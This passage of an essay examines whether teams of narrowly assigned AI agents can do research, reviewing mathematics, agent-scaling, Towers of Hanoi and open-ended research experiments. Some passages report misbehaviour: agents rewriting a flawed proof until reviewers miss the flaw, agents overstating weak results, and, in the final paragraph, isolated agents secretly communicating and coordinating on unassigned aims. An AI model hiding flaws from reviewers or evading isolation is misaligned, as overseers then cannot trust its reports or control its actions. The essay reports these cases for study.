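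The lack of a better example is only moderate evidence against the component claim, because few researchers have had reason to keep people out of their projects. Doing so just to test a philosophical point would waste grant money.

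## What teams of AI agents in narrow roles have achieved

Companies have an incentive to take people out of research projects because people are slow and expensive. By 2026, several groups had built teams of AI agents that divide a project much as a laboratory does. One agent reads the literature, another writes code and another looks for mistakes. These agents resemble the specialists in the analogy, but in many of these teams they all run on the same general model with different instructions.

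These agents are general models given narrow roles, so they resemble a laboratory's staff more closely than a collection of AlphaFolds would, but they don't answer the objection that every human specialist is a general agent. They are less like human specialists in what they know, because copies of one model differ only in what they have seen since the project began. The team can still gain from working in parallel, giving each agent less to keep track of, and having work checked by an agent that didn't do it, but it doesn't gain from divided expertise, which Read's pencil was meant to illustrate.

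### Google's AI co-mathematician

Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues (2026), in *AI co-mathematician*, describe a team of this kind that Google DeepMind built to help mathematicians. It runs on ordinary Gemini models without any special training, and its agents have four kinds of role:

- The *project coordinator* talks with the mathematician, writes down the research question and the goals, and starts one or more workstreams for each goal.
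- A *workstream coordinator* plans the steps toward one goal, creates other agents to take them, and writes up the results.
- *Sub-agents* take the steps. Some search the literature, some write and run code, and some try to prove statements using a version of Gemini that reasons for longer.
- *Reviewers* check the code and the write-up. A workstream can't finish until all of them approve its report.

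The agents share files and message one another. Zheng and colleagues found that agents, like people in organizations, needed a clear way to pass a problem up to whoever could deal with it.

In the example session, a mathematician wants an upper limit on the size of a sofa that can get around both left-hand and right-hand corners. The project coordinator first asks which version of the problem he means and what would count as success. It then proposes goals, such as reading earlier proofs, building a search program and running the search, and he approves them after changing the wording. When the search is too slow, the reviewers keep rejecting the code, and the project coordinator asks him for an idea. He suggests a way to rule out more cases early, and the work continues.

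So the coordinators and the human mathematician make the plan. The mathematician must approve the goals before any work starts, and he can redirect the work at any time. This is closer to Boeing's way of working than to Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle, and it does not support the planning claim.

The system's best result depended on an agent going beyond its role. Marc Lackenby, an early user, asked about groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. He wanted to know whether every finite group can be defined by a list of rules such that dropping any one of them would make the group infinite. One workstream coordinator had found examples that suggested the answer was "no" but didn't settle the question, and was ready to stop there. A reviewer, whose role was to find faults in the report, noticed a method that could prove the answer was "yes". The coordinator switched to that method, but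 a reviewer found a gap in its proof. Lackenby read the rejected proof, thought the strategy was very clever, and realized that he knew how to fill the gap.

A narrow proof checker like Lean could have rejected the faulty proof but could not have suggested the method. The actual reviewer could suggest it because it had as much knowledge of group theory as the agent whose work it was checking. Lackenby said that the system works best when the user knows the area, and his own role in this case supports this.

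Another early user, Gergely Bérczi, asked about conjectured patterns in a family of coefficients. The agents computed some cases, and the workstream coordinator found that one conjecture was false for the first two values and that its own proof plan wouldn't work. Another agent then proposed a proof of the corrected conjecture. People were still checking that proof when Zheng and colleagues published. Changing the question when the results don't fit is a large part of integration, and here a general model did some of it.

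Zheng and colleagues picked these cases and say other users found the system less effective. They also think current models have far worse judgment than people when something unplanned goes wrong. Sometimes an agent that can't fix a flawed argument keeps rewriting it until the reviewers no longer see the flaw. In other cases the agents never agree, and the revisions get steadily worse.

Epoch AI, an organization that measures AI progress, tested the system more broadly on the hardest tier of its FrontierMath problems. The co-mathematician solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48 percent, without human help. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it builds on, had scored 19 percent. But Epoch's usual test limits how much a model can write, while the co-mathematician had no such limit and up to 48 hours per problem. The improvement could have come from the division of labor, the extra computation or both.

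On one problem from Google's own tests, the co-mathematician turned a question about tilings into a logic puzzle and gave it to a standard solving program. The solver was as narrow as AlphaFold, and it did a task that Gemini on its own had attempted by pure theory. But a general agent had to recognize that the question could take this form, and then adapt it in several ways that weren't obvious.

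### When a team beats one agent

An experiment has to give single agents and teams the same computing budget to separate the effect of organization from the effect of computing. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and four kinds of team. In the simplest, the agents worked separately and a program combined their answers. In the other three, agents reported to an orchestrator, debated as equals, or did both. All agents had the same tools, and single agents got more rounds of work to make up for working alone.

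The table gives the average score of single agents on six kinds of task and the relative change in that score with the best and worst kinds of team.

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
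| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

In financial analysis, the best team had an orchestrator and raised the score from 34.9 to 63.1 percent. One agent looked at news and regulation, another read company filings, and a third studied the effects on operations. They could work in parallel, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

Every kind of team did badly at crafting in Minecraft, a video game about building things from blocks. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although looking up the recipe was instantaneous and every agent could see the inventory. The agents then spent much of their budget communicating with one another.

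The financial and Minecraft tasks scored 0.41 and 0.42 for complexity on Kim and colleagues' scale from 0 to 1, so complexity alone doesn't explain the difference. The results differed because the financial tasks split into parallel parts, while each step in Minecraft depended on the one before. Averaged over all the tasks and kinds of team, teams did 0.3 percent worse than single agents, but this average is almost useless for predicting how a team will do on a particular task.

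Teams also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent already scored above about 45 percent. This is only a rule of thumb, and the best team at office work was an exception. If it holds, better models will make teams less useful for today's tasks, though people will presumably try teams on harder ones.

The experiment may understate the benefits of teams. It didn't count the time that parallel work saves, and no team had more than four agents. Its strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the best available, although Kim and colleagues report that newer ones did best in the same arrangements. More importantly for the analogy, the experiment varied how agents communicate, not how much each agent knows. The results show the drawbacks of dividing work among generalists, and narrow systems would probably handle a badly divided task less well.

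Cemri and colleagues (2025) identified 14 ways such teams fail, which Kim and colleagues sort into bad specifications, misunderstandings between agents and inadequate checking. *Organizing Intelligence* cites Cemri and colleagues' finding that teams failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks, depending on the system and the work. A single agent might have failed on the same tasks, so these rates don't show that forming a team was a mistake. Human projects fail in similar ways. For example, the maker of Apollo 13's oxygen tank was told the right voltage but didn't act on it.

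*Organizing Intelligence* also cites a finding by Kim and colleagues that agents working without coordination amplify errors up to 17.2 times. This figure estimates how much extra work coordination failures caused, whereas the teams' rate of failed tasks was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of single agents. With an orchestrator to check the results, the figure for extra work fell to 4.4. Poor organization therefore seems to increase wasted effort far more than it increases wrong answers.

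Results from larger teams building apps fit Becker and Murphy's account of coordination costs. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that each agent used less text as the team grew to about eight members, and more after that. This measures text use rather than the quality of the apps, so the best team size for quality could be different.

Recent progress seems to owe more to better models than to better teams. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of the FrontierMath problems, about twice the co-mathematician's score on the original set four months earlier. *Organizing Intelligence* reports that Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, attributes less than 10 percent of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents. OpenAI's researchers have also found that agents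 being trained to work as a team easily slip into working separately. If these accounts are right, the division of labor among AI agents is still rather primitive, and its modest record is weak evidence about what it could eventually achieve.

### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) divided a task as finely as possible and succeeded, even though it consisted entirely of sequential steps and such a task seems poorly suited to division.

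Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Even advanced LLMs usually fail beyond five or six disks if they have to write out the whole solution, because one mistake ruins everything after it.

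Meyerson and colleagues gave every move to a separate agent running on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. The agent received the positions of the disks, the previous move and a method for solving the puzzle. It returned the next move and the new positions, which the system passed to the next agent.

To catch mistakes, the system asked several agents for each move and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of every other. It also threw away answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because these were often signs of a confused agent. Suppose each agent is right with probability *p*, its errors are independent of the others' and there is only one tempting wrong answer. If the system requires a lead of *k* votes, the right answer wins with probability

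*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*).

If *p* is 99.9 percent, close to what the small model achieved with short answers, the chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right without voting is practically zero. Requiring a lead of two votes raises it to about 35 percent, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9 percent. More votes require more model calls, but the necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only a slightly larger lead.

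In practice, the errors weren't completely independent, and one move took 18 rounds of voting, but the system solved the whole puzzle without a mistake.

This worked where the Minecraft teams failed partly because the agents didn't need to discuss their work. Each agent could learn all it needed about the work so far from the positions of the disks and the previous move. The system could also hold as many votes as it needed, while the Minecraft teams' messages counted against a fixed budget.

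The experiment is good evidence that a collection can carry out a very long procedure even if each member sees only one step. It also supports the component claim for this kind of work. GPT-4.1 mini is a general model, but moving a disk by a given rule uses hardly any of its generality, and a short ordinary program could do the same job. The human computers at Los Alamos, who only multiplied or only added, had already shown much the same thing. The new result is that voting can make unreliable parts reliable enough for a million steps in a row.

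### From carrying out a method to finding one

Meyerson and colleagues chose a task with a known solution. They divided it into steps, put the method in every agent's instructions and told the agents what information to pass on. They did this to separate *execution* (following a plan) from *insight* (coming up with one), and their experiment tests only execution.

Voting strengthens whatever view the agents already favor, so it helps with execution, where each agent is much more likely to be right than wrong. In research, the right idea may start out as a minority view. If each agent has a 40 percent chance of proposing the right idea and otherwise proposes the same wrong one, the formula gives the right idea only a 23 percent chance of winning when a three-vote lead is required. Requiring a ten-vote lead reduces that chance to below 2 percent.

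*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) gives the example of stomach ulcers. For decades, researchers disagreed about whether excess acid or bacteria caused them. A study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria, and most of the field settled on acid. A few researchers kept working on bacteria and eventually turned out to be right. A vote among doctors in 1960 would probably have chosen acid, and asking more doctors would only have made the wrong answer look more certain.

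Singer and Garzino Demo conclude that breakthroughs are more likely to come from AI teams whose members reason differently, and that current teams don't yet have the right kind of diversity. A protein predictor and a theorem prover differ far more than two copies of Gemini do, so a defender of narrow systems might welcome this argument. But diverse researchers benefit from one another only if they can use what the others find. In Singer and Garzino Demo's own example, Watson and Crick worked out the structure of DNA partly from Rosalind Franklin's X-ray data. Their methods were quite different from hers, but they could use her data because they understood what it ruled out.

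Meyerson and colleagues have also tried dividing up some of the planning. In a preliminary experiment on multiplying large numbers, some agents proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, others voted on the proposals, and a third group solved the smallest pieces. The results were promising, but arithmetic textbooks already explain how to split a multiplication, so this is still far from dividing a problem that nobody has solved.

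They leave open whether some important problems can't be divided this way, or would take too much computing to divide. Zheng and colleagues suspect that much of mathematics is like this, because discovering the right sequence of steps is often "synonymous with solving the problem itself".

### Open research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, giving agents a question without a method and asking experts to judge the answer. They took the questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. For each paper, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 received the research question, six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model and access to other computers for its experiments. It could also ask a second agent and outside AI tools to review its drafts.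 The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

The agents wrote all the code, ran the experiments and produced papers without human help, but the original authors gave these papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had started with ideas much like the authors' own, but rejected them based on results from small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as important findings.

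Dividing the roles of author and reviewer didn't solve the problem. The AI reviewers never accepted a draft in dozens of rounds, and they raised many of the same objections that human experts raised later. But the author agents mostly added caveats instead of redesigning the research. Each author agent gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed its approach after that, although it finished with more than half its model budget unspent. Lackenby's project, by contrast, took a new direction when a reviewer suggested one, and had a human expert who could see what to do with a failed proof.

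These agents had criticism but lacked the ability to decide that the project needed a different design. Drexler's critics expect this part of integration to require a broad mind. The agents did it badly despite their broad knowledge, so breadth is clearly not enough. A collection of narrow systems would have to make the same decision with narrower knowledge.

Two papers are a small sample, and each project had one main agent rather than a large team. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. But a repeat of one project with an OpenAI model and different software produced nearly all the same failures. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better. The recent results in mathematics don't contradict their findings, because those problems were already precisely stated, whereas the agents here had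 to work out what would count as a good answer.

### Separate roles and separate aims

Meyerson and colleagues think that dividing work very finely could also make AI safer. They give reasons similar to those El-Mhamdi and colleagues give for preferring specialized parts, and add that agents working independently have less chance to conspire. This is plausible for an agent that moves one disk and then stops.

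It is less plausible for the agents in a research team, whose jobs may require them to work for hours, write programs and exchange messages. *Organizing Intelligence* recounts that during an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026, hundreds of supposedly isolated agents found a way to communicate and coordinated on aims that nobody had assigned, so giving agents separate roles does not guarantee that their aims will stay separate.
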